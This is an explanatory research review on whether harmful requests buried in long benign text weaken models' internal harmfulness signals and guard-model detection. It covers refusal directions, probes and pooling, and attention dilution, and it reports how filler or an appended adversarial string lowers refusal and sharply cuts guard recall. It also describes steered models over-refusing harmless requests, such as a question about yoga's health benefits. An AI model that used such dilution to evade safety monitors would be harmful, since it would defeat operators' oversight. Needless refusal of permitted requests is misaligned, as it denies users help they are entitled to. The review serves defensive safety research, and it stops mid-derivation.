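# Does a language model's internal harmfulness signal weaken when a harmful request is surrounded by benign text?

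## What the harmfulness signal is and where it can weaken

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers before it writes a reply, and those numbers differ between harmful and harmless requests. The harmfulness signal is any pattern in the numbers that separates the two. Researchers study it partly to learn why models refuse some requests and answer others. A small classifier can also use the signal to detect harmful requests. This takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the numbers, so a company can run the classifier on every message. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind classifiers that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

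The best-known experiments on the harmfulness signal used bare requests about a sentence long. Real inputs often include other text, such as a contract, a code repository, a list of errands, or hours of conversation, and a harmful request can appear anywhere in it. Researchers disagree about whether the signal weakens in these cases and, if it does, what exactly weakens.

A user might write, "Suggest a name for my bakery. Write a note threatening my neighbour. Then convert five miles to kilometres." The middle sentence is the *harmful span*, the text that contains the harmful request. The benign sentences around it are *filler*. The *harmful share* is the length of the harmful span divided by the length of the whole input, here six words out of eighteen, or one third. One harmful sentence in a long contract might have a share of one thousandth.

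### How a model processes text

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called the token's *activation* at that layer. A list of 4,000 numbers is also a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, so researchers talk about activation space and directions within it.

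Each layer updates the activations in two steps. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write them as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The MLP step works on each token by itself. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens, and in outline it is a weighted average over the current token and the ones before it:

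$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} = 1$$

The model computes the vector $v_j$ from the activation of token $j$, and the weight $a_{ij}$ from how well tokens $i$ and $j$ match. Each layer computes many such averages in parallel, and each one is called an attention *head*. Because the weights in a head sum to one, more weight on one token means less for the others. The standard formula, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), uses a mask to set the weight of every token after $i$ to zero.

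Because of that mask, the activation of token $i$ at any layer depends only on the text up to and including that token, which matters for every experiment on embedded requests. At the bottom of the stack, the activation depends on token $i$ and its position. One layer up, it depends on the bottom-layer activations of tokens 1 to $i$, and therefore on those tokens. The same step repeats at each layer. In the example, the bakery sentence can change the activations at the words about the neighbour, because those words attend back to it, but the later request to convert miles cannot.

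Commercial services rely on this property. OpenAI's developer guide to prompt caching explains that the service saves the intermediate states for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them whenever a later request opens with the same tokens, whatever comes next. A change near the start of the prompt prevents reuse from that point on. Some designs lack this property. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) describes a variant in which tokens inside the prompt attend forwards as well as backwards, so benign text after a harmful request could alter the states computed for that request.

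### Directions in activation space

The simplest way to find the signal is to subtract two averages. A researcher collects a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, runs each through the model, and records the activation $x(t)$ of each request $t$ at one chosen layer and token. The difference of means is

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

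The vector $r$ points from the average activation for harmless requests to the average activation for harmful ones. To score a new input, the researcher projects its activation onto $r$, which measures how far the activation lies in that direction.

The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common but keeps every difference between them, including those unrelated to harm. If the harmful examples are all blunt one-line commands and the harmless ones are chattier, the direction will reflect some bluntness as well as harm. A harmful request inside a long, polite document could then score lower for reasons that have little to do with harm.

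The formula yields more than one kind of direction. Researchers usually read the *harmfulness direction* at the last token of the request. Adding the *refusal direction* makes a model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the two directions to be distinct.

Arditi and colleagues made the refusal direction famous. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a difference of means at every layer, at each of the template tokens that follow the instruction (the fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's). From these candidates they kept the one that best switched refusal off and on in a separate validation set, with little other change in the model's behaviour. Then they ran two interventions. To erase the direction, they subtracted each activation's component along it, at every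 layer and every token:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} x)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. To induce refusal, they added $r$ to the activations at a single layer.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports tests on 13 open chat models, from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Unmodified, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. They refused less often and produced unsafe answers when the researchers erased a single direction from each model's internal activations. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". That reply fits a caution in the team's April 2024 preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, that the direction may represent something like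 "harm" or "danger". The team also said they did not know how the model computes it from the text.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) complicated this 2024 picture in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, professional advice and questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly different, with typical pairs having a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them had a similar effect, making the model more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. Erasing a direction was more selective. With the safety direction erased, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities.

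Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions an experimenter needs to use at once to control refusal. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and several different directions each worked about equally well. Five directions together did not reliably control refusals that follow from an instruction to refuse everything. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that mistaken refusals of harmless requests spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones.

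The 2024 result still holds for ordinary safety refusals, but the direction it identified is one of several that control refusal. A lower reading along one direction for an embedded request therefore does not prove that the model has lost the information, which may persist along another. The evidence also comes from open models. Joad and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and Arditi and colleagues warned that their finding might not apply to larger proprietary models.

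### Probes, thresholds and error rates

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. The linear kind computes a weighted sum $w^{\top}x + b$ and squashes it into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function $\sigma$. To train one, Kramár and colleagues collect labelled prompts, record the activations at a layer in the middle of the model, and adjust the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe puts more confidence in the wrong label. In use, the probe flags an input when

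$$\sigma(w^{\top}x + b) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator picks.

The weights $w$ are also a direction, so a linear probe and a difference of means score an input in the same way and differ only in how they find the direction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on one 8-billion-parameter model. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, trained probes were better at detecting the behaviour, while differences of means were better at changing what the model did. The reverse was true for sycophancy. A direction that steers a model well may therefore be a mediocre detector, and experiments that track a steering direction through long inputs may understate what a trained probe could still detect.

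A *monitor* is any system that checks traffic for harmful use. It can be a probe, a general language model with a suitable prompt, or a *guard model*, which is a separate language model trained to label text safe or unsafe. A monitor's *miss rate* is the fraction of harmful inputs it does not flag, and its *false-alarm rate* is the fraction of harmless inputs it does flag. Raising the threshold for flagging an input reduces false alarms but increases misses, so choosing the threshold is a policy decision. Kramár and colleagues weighted an error rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss rate when choosing theirs, because nearly all real traffic is harmless.

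Researchers use *AUROC* to compare monitors without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms are kept rare. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, a broader category than harmful requests. The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught only 43 per cent of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55 per cent.

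AUROC can also hide the kind of damage that embedding might do. Suppose filler lowers the score of every long input, harmful or harmless, by the same amount. The ordering among long inputs stays the same, and so does their AUROC, but an operator who set the threshold on short prompts will now miss many of the harmful long ones. The AUROC would show no weakening, while the miss rate at the old threshold could show a large increase, and both measurements would be correct. Bajwa and Poesio give a related reason for preferring AUROC in their study, which is that thresholds are not comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data, but an operator still has to set one.

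### Three places where the signal can weaken

In the bakery prompt, the harmfulness signal could be weaker at the harmful span itself, "Write a note threatening my neighbour", than it would be if that sentence stood alone. Only text before the span can cause this. A sentence about a bakery probably changes little, but if the prompt had opened with "Here is a scene from my crime novel", the same words would mean something different, and the activations would probably differ too.

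The signal can also fail to reach the *decision token*, the last token before the model answers, which is usually part of the template marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model produces the first word of its reply from the activation at this token. Refusing from the first word therefore depends on the information that attention has moved there from the harmful span, either directly or through the tokens in between. Attention to the text about the bakery and the miles can reduce how much of that information arrives.

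Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions and added a string optimised to prevent refusal to the end of each. In the one small model they tested this on, Qwen 1.8B, the reading along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests at the last token, where the model decides whether to refuse. The attention heads that normally contribute most to that reading had shifted their attention from the instruction to the string. Because the string came after the instruction, it cannot have changed the activations there, so the signal must have been lost between the instruction and the last token. A random string of the same length left the reading high, so adding that few tokens was not enough to lower it. The experiment used only one adversarial string, so it is weak evidence about the effect of pages of ordinary prose.

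The last place the signal can weaken is outside the model, when a monitor combines scores from different tokens. Many monitors score every token and then combine the scores with a *pooling* rule, such as the mean or the maximum. If a probe gives each of six harmful words a score of 3 and every other word 0, the mean over eighteen words is 1. Adding another eighteen harmless words at the end lowers the mean to 0.5, even though the harmful words' scores haven't changed. The maximum stays at 3. Text added at the end cannot change earlier scores, so it can never lower the maximum.

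This effect also appears without long documents. Bajwa and Poesio left the template tokens out of their high-stakes probes because those tokens, identical in every example, made up 53 per cent of a training row and were diluting the pooled score. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), which used texts of at most 512 tokens, changing only the pooling rule gave an average AUROC of 0.95 with the last token, 0.88 with the maximum and 0.85 with the mean. Taking the maximum avoids the dilution caused by averaging, but a single high score on a harmless word can cause a false positive.

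It is not always clear from published examples which of these losses occurred. McKenzie and colleagues report that their probe's score could fall when a high-stakes request followed a low-stakes one, as in a prompt that asks for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for ways to harass people in the street. Because the itinerary request came first, it could have changed the activations at the harmful words. The probe also pooled over the whole prompt with learned weights, so the itinerary request could instead have lowered the score through the pooling. Moving it to the end would help distinguish the two explanations, because any remaining drop could not have come from changed activations at the harmful words. Scoring only the harmful words, with the itinerary request still in front of them, would be a more direct test.

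### Three views of what happens

On the *dilution* view, benign text drowns out the signal, so the reading should fall as the harmful share of the input shrinks, whatever the benign text is about. On a second view, the model still represents the harm in an embedded request but does not act on it, so a probe for harmfulness should keep working on inputs that the model fails to refuse. On a third view, the signal is a judgement about the whole context rather than the harmful passage alone, so a lower reading may be correct for a threatening note that is part of a novel.

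## The view that benign text dilutes the signal

Suppose a harmful request of 30 tokens sits inside a long document. At the decision token, each attention head gives every token up to that point a score. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into weights by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

If each of the $n$ harmful tokens scores $g$ higher than each of the $N$ filler tokens, the harmful span's share of the head's attention is

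$$A = \frac{n\,e^{g}}{n\,e^{g} + N}$$

With $n = 30$ and $g = 3$, a harmful token gets about 20 times the weight of a filler token. The span receives about 67 per cent of the attention with 300 filler tokens and 2 per cent with 30,000. The head's output is a weighted average, so the request's contribution to it shrinks by the same factor of about 34. The share depends on the ratio of $e^g$ to $N$, so keeping it at 67 per cent would require $g$ to grow with the logarithm of $N$, here from 3 to 7.6.

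This arithmetic is the core of the dilution view. It assumes that $g$ stays fixed as the input grows, and it does not determine how far the share can fall before the model's verdict changes.

### Why attention spreads out

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that a softmax head cannot stay focused on a few tokens indefinitely. Suppose every score lies between a minimum $m$ and a maximum $M$. In an input of $T$ tokens, the numerator of any weight is at most $e^M$ and the denominator is at least $T e^m$, so

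$$a_j \le \frac{e^{M-m}}{T}$$

They also showed that scores in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary stay within fixed limits, however long the input is. Every weight must therefore approach zero as the input grows.

How soon this happens depends on the spread $M - m$. When Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of code to Gemma 2B, a small open model, the spread averaged 5.7 across the attention heads and reached 14.8 in one head. At a spread of 5.7, a 30-token span among 30,000 filler tokens could receive at most 23 per cent of the attention, even if every filler token had the lowest possible score. At 14.8, it could receive more than 99 per cent. The theorem guarantees that dilution eventually occurs, but heads with the largest spreads could still focus on a short span at the text lengths people use today.

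The number of close competitors matters as well as the total length. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, proved that if $m$ other tokens score within $\Delta$ of a target token, the target's weight is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + m\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

If a fixed fraction of the text scores that close to the target, the target's weight falls to zero as the text grows. They call this *score dilution*. In one experiment, models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters had to find a one-line bug in a code repository. Accuracy fell sharply as the surrounding code grew to 10,000 lines, even though the bug stayed the same.

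One remedy is to enlarge all score gaps as the input gets longer. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the input length. With this change, a model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens translated longer ones better. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proved that the logarithm is the critical rate in a simplified model of attention. With much less scaling, all tokens collapse to a single direction, and with much more, attention stops mixing information between tokens.

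However, Hayase and Karakida (2026) showed in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the logarithm is not always the right rate, because the right rate depends on how many tokens score close to the maximum. In their tests, a pretrained Qwen model predicted long texts best when the scaling grew roughly as the square of the logarithm or slightly faster. A small model that learned its own scaling ended up near the square root of the logarithm.

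Whether dilution matters at ordinary lengths therefore depends on the size of $g$ in real models. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured it in Llama 3.1 8B, in the heads that locate the passage containing the answer to a question. The passage's average score was about 7 to 10 higher than that of a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 higher than that of passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. With these gaps, the formula gives a 30-token span among 30,000 filler tokens 52 to 96 per cent of the attention when the filler is the repeated sentence, and 1 to 2 per cent when it is related passages. The opening example with $g = 3$ is therefore realistic for related text but greatly overstates dilution by meaningless padding. The gap for harmful text could differ from both, because these heads were locating the answer to a stated question.

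### Guard models miss harmful spans in long inputs

The fullest evidence for dilution comes from guard models. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, took harmful and harmless examples from 17 safety benchmarks and placed each one in English Wikipedia text, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. The examples were either user prompts or model replies, and they appeared at five positions from the start of the text to the end. The researchers discarded any Wikipedia passage that at least one of several guard models marked unsafe. They tested 13 guards, two of which have both a strict and a loose mode, giving 15 sets of results.

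From the shortest inputs to the longest, the guards' recall on harmful inputs, which is the fraction they flagged, fell by 50 points on average. Their recall on harmless inputs, the fraction they correctly passed, fell by only 1.3 points. The guards differed widely, as these five examples show:

| Guard model | Harmful inputs flagged at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words | False-alarm rate, shortest to longest |
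|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 84% | 81% | 69% | 19% to 20% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92% | 87% | 50% | 33% to 22% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% | 15% to 5% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 66% | 26% | 15% | 8% to 2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 16% to 43% |

WildGuard's false alarms rose because about 40 per cent of its answers to the longest inputs were unreadable, and the researchers counted every unreadable answer as an error. Three other guards had the same problem to a lesser degree. These unreadable answers do not explain the main result, because recall on harmful inputs also fell by an average of 50 points in the eleven sets of results that had almost none.

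In those eleven sets, the false-alarm rate also fell by about 8 points. The guards had become more likely to label any input safe, so an operator could partly compensate by lowering the threshold for flagging long inputs. It is unclear how much of the lost detection this would recover, because the researchers measured the guards' underlying scores only on harmful inputs.

#### Separating the harmful share from length

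As these inputs get longer, the harmful share of the text gets smaller. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues built a control in which they repeated each harmful example until it filled the whole input. The control inputs still grew to 32,768 words, but they contained no filler to dilute the harm.

With Wikipedia filler, the share of harmful inputs that the guards flagged fell 50.9 points, from 76 per cent at 256 words to 25 per cent at 32,768. With repeated copies, it fell 17.9 points, from 85 to 68 per cent. Length alone therefore lowers detection somewhat, which the researchers attribute to causes such as the limits of the guards' context windows. If the two effects add, the benign text accounts for the other 33 points.

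The control probably understates how much length impairs the guard's ability to detect harm. An input made of copies of a 100-word example repeats the harmful content more than 300 times, and this repetition may offset some of the effect of length.

A bigger difficulty is that replacing the filler with copies of the threat removes the benign text's meaning as well as its bulk. A guard that classified the input as a whole might label 32,000 words of threats unsafe and an encyclopedia containing one threat safe. This would produce the same pattern of results even if the guard's attention to the threat had never weakened.

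#### Position and type of filler

In LongGuard's results, guards detected harmful spans in user prompts more often at the very start or end than in the middle. This advantage grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. In model replies, it grew from almost nothing to 18 points, and nearly all of it came from spans at the start. These results contradict the share formula, which has no term for position and so predicts that a harmful span should be equally easy to detect anywhere in the text.

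At 32,768 words, recall for spans at the end of a prompt dropped from 55 to 31 per cent, so even that advantage was not stable. For some guards, recall hardly depended on position, and two detected almost nothing at any position in inputs of 8,192 words or more. The harmful share was the same at every position, so it cannot explain these differences. A defender of the dilution view could plausibly reply that $g$ varies with position, but then the harmful share would no longer predict recall by itself.

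The guards flagged 1.7 to 4.5 points more harmful inputs when the Wikipedia passages used as filler were related to the harmful span. This was unexpected, because the score gaps that Gao and colleagues measured suggest that related text should compete more for attention and make the harm harder to find. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the subject of risk active throughout the input. Related text might also make guards more likely to flag any input, harmful or not, and comparing only harmful inputs cannot rule this out.

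The decline does not depend on encyclopedia text. The researchers repeated the test on six guards with other filler, and recall fell by 41 points with real chat logs, 35 with source code and 33 with Chinese Wikipedia. These inputs are still artificial because the harmful span has no connection to the text around it, whereas someone who pastes a long document into a chatbot usually asks about that document.

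### From attention to the verdict

To find out how filler changes a verdict, Chen and colleagues examined the internals of six of the guards at the decision token. They first measured the total attention from this token to the harmful span, averaged over all heads and layers. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, this attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while attention to the filler rose. When copies of the harmful example filled the input instead, attention to the harmful text rose.

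They then measured the *margin*, which is the guard's raw score for answering "unsafe" minus its raw score for answering "safe". A positive margin produces an unsafe verdict. As the filler grew, the average margin on harmful inputs fell in all six guards, and in several, much of the distribution moved below zero. With repeated copies, most guards' margins stayed level or rose slightly.

Attention, margin and recall could all decline with length without affecting one another. To check this, the researchers calculated partial correlations across 48 data points, from the six guards at eight lengths each. These correlations measure how closely two quantities vary together after the variation that length predicts is removed from both. They were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall.

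The correlation of 0.83 is nearly automatic, since the sign of the margin determines the verdict. The correlation of 0.65 is more informative. It means attention accounts for about 42 per cent of the variation in margin that length does not predict. But the 48 points come from only six guards, so the correlation may partly reflect fixed differences between them. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with a causal chain rather than proof of one.

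#### Interventions on attention

A stronger test is to change what a guard can attend to. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, the six guards flagged 47.8 per cent of harmful inputs. That share rose to 70.2 per cent when the researchers hid all the filler from attention, leaving only the harmful span and the template tokens. It fell to 24.0 per cent when they instead hid the harmful span and left an equal amount of random filler visible, so reducing the visible text helped only when the harmful span remained.

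The guards also flagged 24 per cent of these inputs when no harmful text was visible, so up to half of their original detections may have had little to do with the harmful span.

The 70 per cent, on the other hand, may be too low. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that hiding filler can reduce a model's accuracy when the remaining tokens keep their original position numbers, because this leaves gaps far larger than any in training. In a simple retrieval task, one model's accuracy fell by 46 points when 32,000 tokens of neutral filler were hidden, but did not fall when the same filler was left visible. If LongGuard's masks left similar gaps, deleting the filler instead of masking it would have helped more.

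The 5 per cent of attention heads that attended most to the harmful span supplied 28 to 52 per cent of all the attention it received. In a more precise intervention, Chen and colleagues selected the 5 per cent of heads that most consistently favoured harmful words over filler words at every length, and increased their attention from the decision token to the harmful span. Multiplying that attention by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change in randomly chosen heads did not help.

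This shows that attention to the harmful span affects the verdict, but the effect is small. An eightfold increase in attention recovered less than a third of the 22 points gained by hiding the filler, even though the increase was larger than the average measured fall in attention. The rest of the loss must come from elsewhere, which could be other heads, tokens that carry information between the span and the decision token, or changed activations at the harmful words themselves.

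#### Attention fell less than the harmful share

The inputs grew 128-fold, and attention to the harmful span fell only three- to fivefold. The simplest version of dilution, in which attention is proportional to the harmful share, is therefore wrong. The softmax formula can accommodate the result once it includes the template tokens, which also receive attention. If their combined weight equals that of $C$ filler tokens, the share becomes

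$$A = \frac{n\,e^{g}}{n\,e^{g} + N + C}$$

and a large $C$ slows the decline. For a 100-word harmful example, a three- to fivefold fall would require the harmful text and the template together to weigh as much as roughly 8,000 to 16,000 words of filler. This treats many different heads as one average head, so it is only a rough check.

At every length, the selective heads also gave each harmful word far more attention than each filler word. At 32,768 words, the most selective 5 per cent of heads in each guard still gave 3 to 15 per cent of their attention to the harmful span, though a 100-word span makes up only 0.3 per cent of such an input. Even so, most of what these heads passed on came from other tokens.

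### Repairs by chunking and sharpening

If filler causes the misses, removing it should prevent them. Chen and colleagues tested *chunked detection*, which splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each piece, and flags the whole input if the guard flags any piece. A threat that makes up 0.3 per cent of the input can then make up most of a piece.

Their other repair keeps the input whole and sharpens the selective heads by dividing the heads' attention scores by a number below 1, called the *temperature*, before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every gap between scores. In the opening example, this would raise $g$ from 3 to 6 and the span's share of attention among 30,000 filler tokens from 2 to 29 per cent. Unlike the earlier intervention on individual heads, this repair does not require knowing where the harmful span is.

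The researchers chose the best settings for each guard according to the input's length and whether it was a prompt or a reply, and they kept every unsafe verdict from the unmodified guard. Across five sets of long inputs, including two sets of attacks, chunking raised the six guards' average score by 22 points and sharpening raised it by 13. The weakest guards gained the most. Chunking added 40 points for NemotronGuard V3 and nothing for PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust.

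On the Wikipedia inputs, they scored the guards with F1, which combines recall with precision, the fraction of flagged inputs that are harmful. The unmodified guards averaged 83 at 256 words and 40 at 32,768. At the longer length, the best chunk size raised the score to 78, and the best sharpening setting raised it to 56.

Sharpening, which acts directly on attention, recovered just over a third of the loss. Chunking recovered almost all of it, but it also shortens the input and removes most of the benign context, so its success fits other explanations of why the guards failed equally well.

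Sharpening also depends on choosing the right heads. When Gao and colleagues lowered the attention temperature of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.9 in all heads, the model answered questions about long texts less accurately. They suggest that the model had learned to work at a temperature of 1, and that changing the temperature afterwards disrupts what it learned.

#### The cost of the repairs

On the Wikipedia inputs, chunking required 1.4 times as much token processing as a single run of the guard at 256 words and 2.9 times as much at 32,768 words. Sharpening required 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. Sharpening needs access to the guard's internals, so only someone with the guard's weights can use it.

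False alarms are the more serious problem. On the same inputs, the average false-alarm rate rose from 17 per cent to 22 with sharpening and to 29 with chunking. Chunking has the same weakness as taking the maximum of many token scores, because one mistake flags the whole text. A 32,768-word input split into 64-word pieces has 512 chances to cause a false alarm, and the guards wrongly flagged 75 per cent of harmless inputs of that length. If mistakes on different pieces were independent, an error rate of only 0.27 per cent per piece would produce that figure.

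These repairs would work less well in ordinary use than their F1 scores suggest. About 58 per cent of the Wikipedia inputs contained a harmful example, so a guard that flagged everything would score 73, compared with chunking's average of 82 across all lengths. Nearly all inputs in real traffic are harmless, so a guard with a false-alarm rate of 29 per cent would be wrong about most of the inputs it flagged.

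### Does dilution occur in chat models?

LongGuard did not measure the harmfulness direction in a chat model. Its closest evidence comes from the general-purpose models that developers had trained into the six guards, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Chen and colleagues ran the same inputs through these models and found that largely the same heads favoured the harmful span. At 32,768 words, the models' most selective heads gave it 2 to 6 per cent of their attention, compared with 3 to 15 per cent in the guards. Guard training seems to have strengthened existing heads, so attention to harmful text may be even weaker in a chat model. These measurements cannot show whether the harmfulness signal also weakens.

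For refusals, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) proposed that long stretches of benign reasoning weaken the refusal-related signal, an effect it calls *refusal dilution*.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) measures harm detection from the activations of two ordinary chat models, each with about 4 billion parameters. The detector compares the activation at a prompt's last token with those of 50 harmful and 50 harmless reference prompts, and scores the prompt according to its nearest neighbours. Its average AUROC fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554, only slightly better than guessing, on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens.

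Most of this drop probably comes from input length rather than dilution. The reference prompts were all short, and activations at the last token shift as the input gets longer, whether or not it is harmful. When Ronchetti used longer reference prompts, the AUROC for long inputs recovered to 0.722. The harm also ran through the whole text of these inputs, so the harmful share had not shrunk much. A separate text classifier detected it about equally well in the first, middle and last 256 tokens. A detector built on short prompts can therefore fail on long ones even when they contain little benign text.

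#### Neutral filler can be harmless

Liu provides the most direct evidence against the idea that surrounding text always dilutes a signal. Liu asked five small models to recall a number from a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Qwen2.5 1.5B still answered at least 96 per cent of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of filler. When Liu replaced the filler with sentences of the same form, some of which gave a different code for the river, accuracy dropped to between 11 and 21 per cent at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

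Liu's results support the link between attention and failure. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the attention left on the correct sentence explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much the added text hurt performance, while the logarithm of length explained at most 8 per cent. Qwen2.5 1.5B's performance hardly changed until attention to the correct sentence fell to about 0.35, and then it deteriorated quickly. A model may therefore tolerate much dilution before its answers change.

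Ordinary Wikipedia text made guards miss harmful spans, whereas neutral filler barely affected Liu's models. One possible reason is that the tasks differ. Liu's question names the river, so an attention head can match that word in the text. A guard has to detect anything harmful, which gives its heads no particular word to match and may make the score gap smaller. The two studies also used different models and filler, so this explanation needs a direct test.

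#### What can survive dilution

Even severe dilution does not necessarily erase the information a model needs. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to name the one relevant document in a large collection. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and the model almost never named the right document. Yet at every size they tested, individual attention heads ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, although the heads also became less accurate as the collection grew. Scaling the attention scores with the logarithm of the number of documents and restricting attention to fewer documents together raised the model's accuracy on one dataset from 0.2 to 20 per cent.

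*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) shows the same separation more cleanly in a small network. The network learned to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16. With an ordinary soft reading, which spreads weight over many candidates, it was right only 42 per cent of the time on sets of 4,096. Mohsenvand then kept the trained weights but changed the reading to use only the best-scoring candidates. Accuracy was at least 99.96 per cent at every set size, so the network had learned the correct comparisons and the soft reading had hidden them.

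## The view that the model registers the harm but does not act on it

Mohsenvand's small network had the right information and lost it only in the final step. A chat model might fail in the same way on a harmful request surrounded by benign text.

On this view, harmfulness and refusal are separate quantities. The harmfulness signal depends on what is being requested, and the refusal signal depends on what the model is about to do. They usually rise and fall together because safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests. If surrounding text lowers only refusal, counting refusals will make the harmfulness signal look weaker than it is.

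### Readings at two tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew this distinction in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They had noticed that chat models refuse much less often when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. So they compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the decision token, which ends the template. The model has read the whole request by both points, so any difference comes from further processing.

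Zhao and colleagues used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They sorted plain requests, with no tricks to evade refusal, by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Refused harmful requests formed one reference cluster and accepted harmless requests formed the other. For any other request, they measured which cluster its activation was closer to at each layer $\ell$. One version of the measure is

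$$d_\ell = \cos(x_\ell, \mu_\ell^{+}) - \cos(x_\ell, \mu_\ell^{-})$$

where $x_\ell$ is the request's activation, $\mu_\ell^{+}$ is the average for refused harmful requests and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ is the average for accepted harmless ones. A positive value means that the request is closer to the harmful cluster.

The model's mistakes are the informative cases. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model had accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the decision token the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model refused them. The researchers also checked the neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the request separated both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all three models.

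The model may not have accepted some of the harmful requests that Zhao and colleagues labelled as accepted. For the readings at the last token of the request, they took their labels from runs without the closing template tokens. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) repeated this procedure on 18 models and found that removing those tokens mostly made the replies incoherent. For Llama 3 8B, the number of harmful requests labelled as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the models did not comply more often.

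Mishra and colleagues then tested the separation with the template in place, on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. Suppose a score depends only on the request and is the same for both models. If it ranks model A's refusals above A's answers 70 per cent of the time, it must do so for model B only 30 per cent of the time, because B refused exactly the requests that A answered. The statistic

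$$\Pi = \mathrm{AUROC}_A + \mathrm{AUROC}_B - 1$$

is then zero. It is positive if each model's score follows that model's own refusals.

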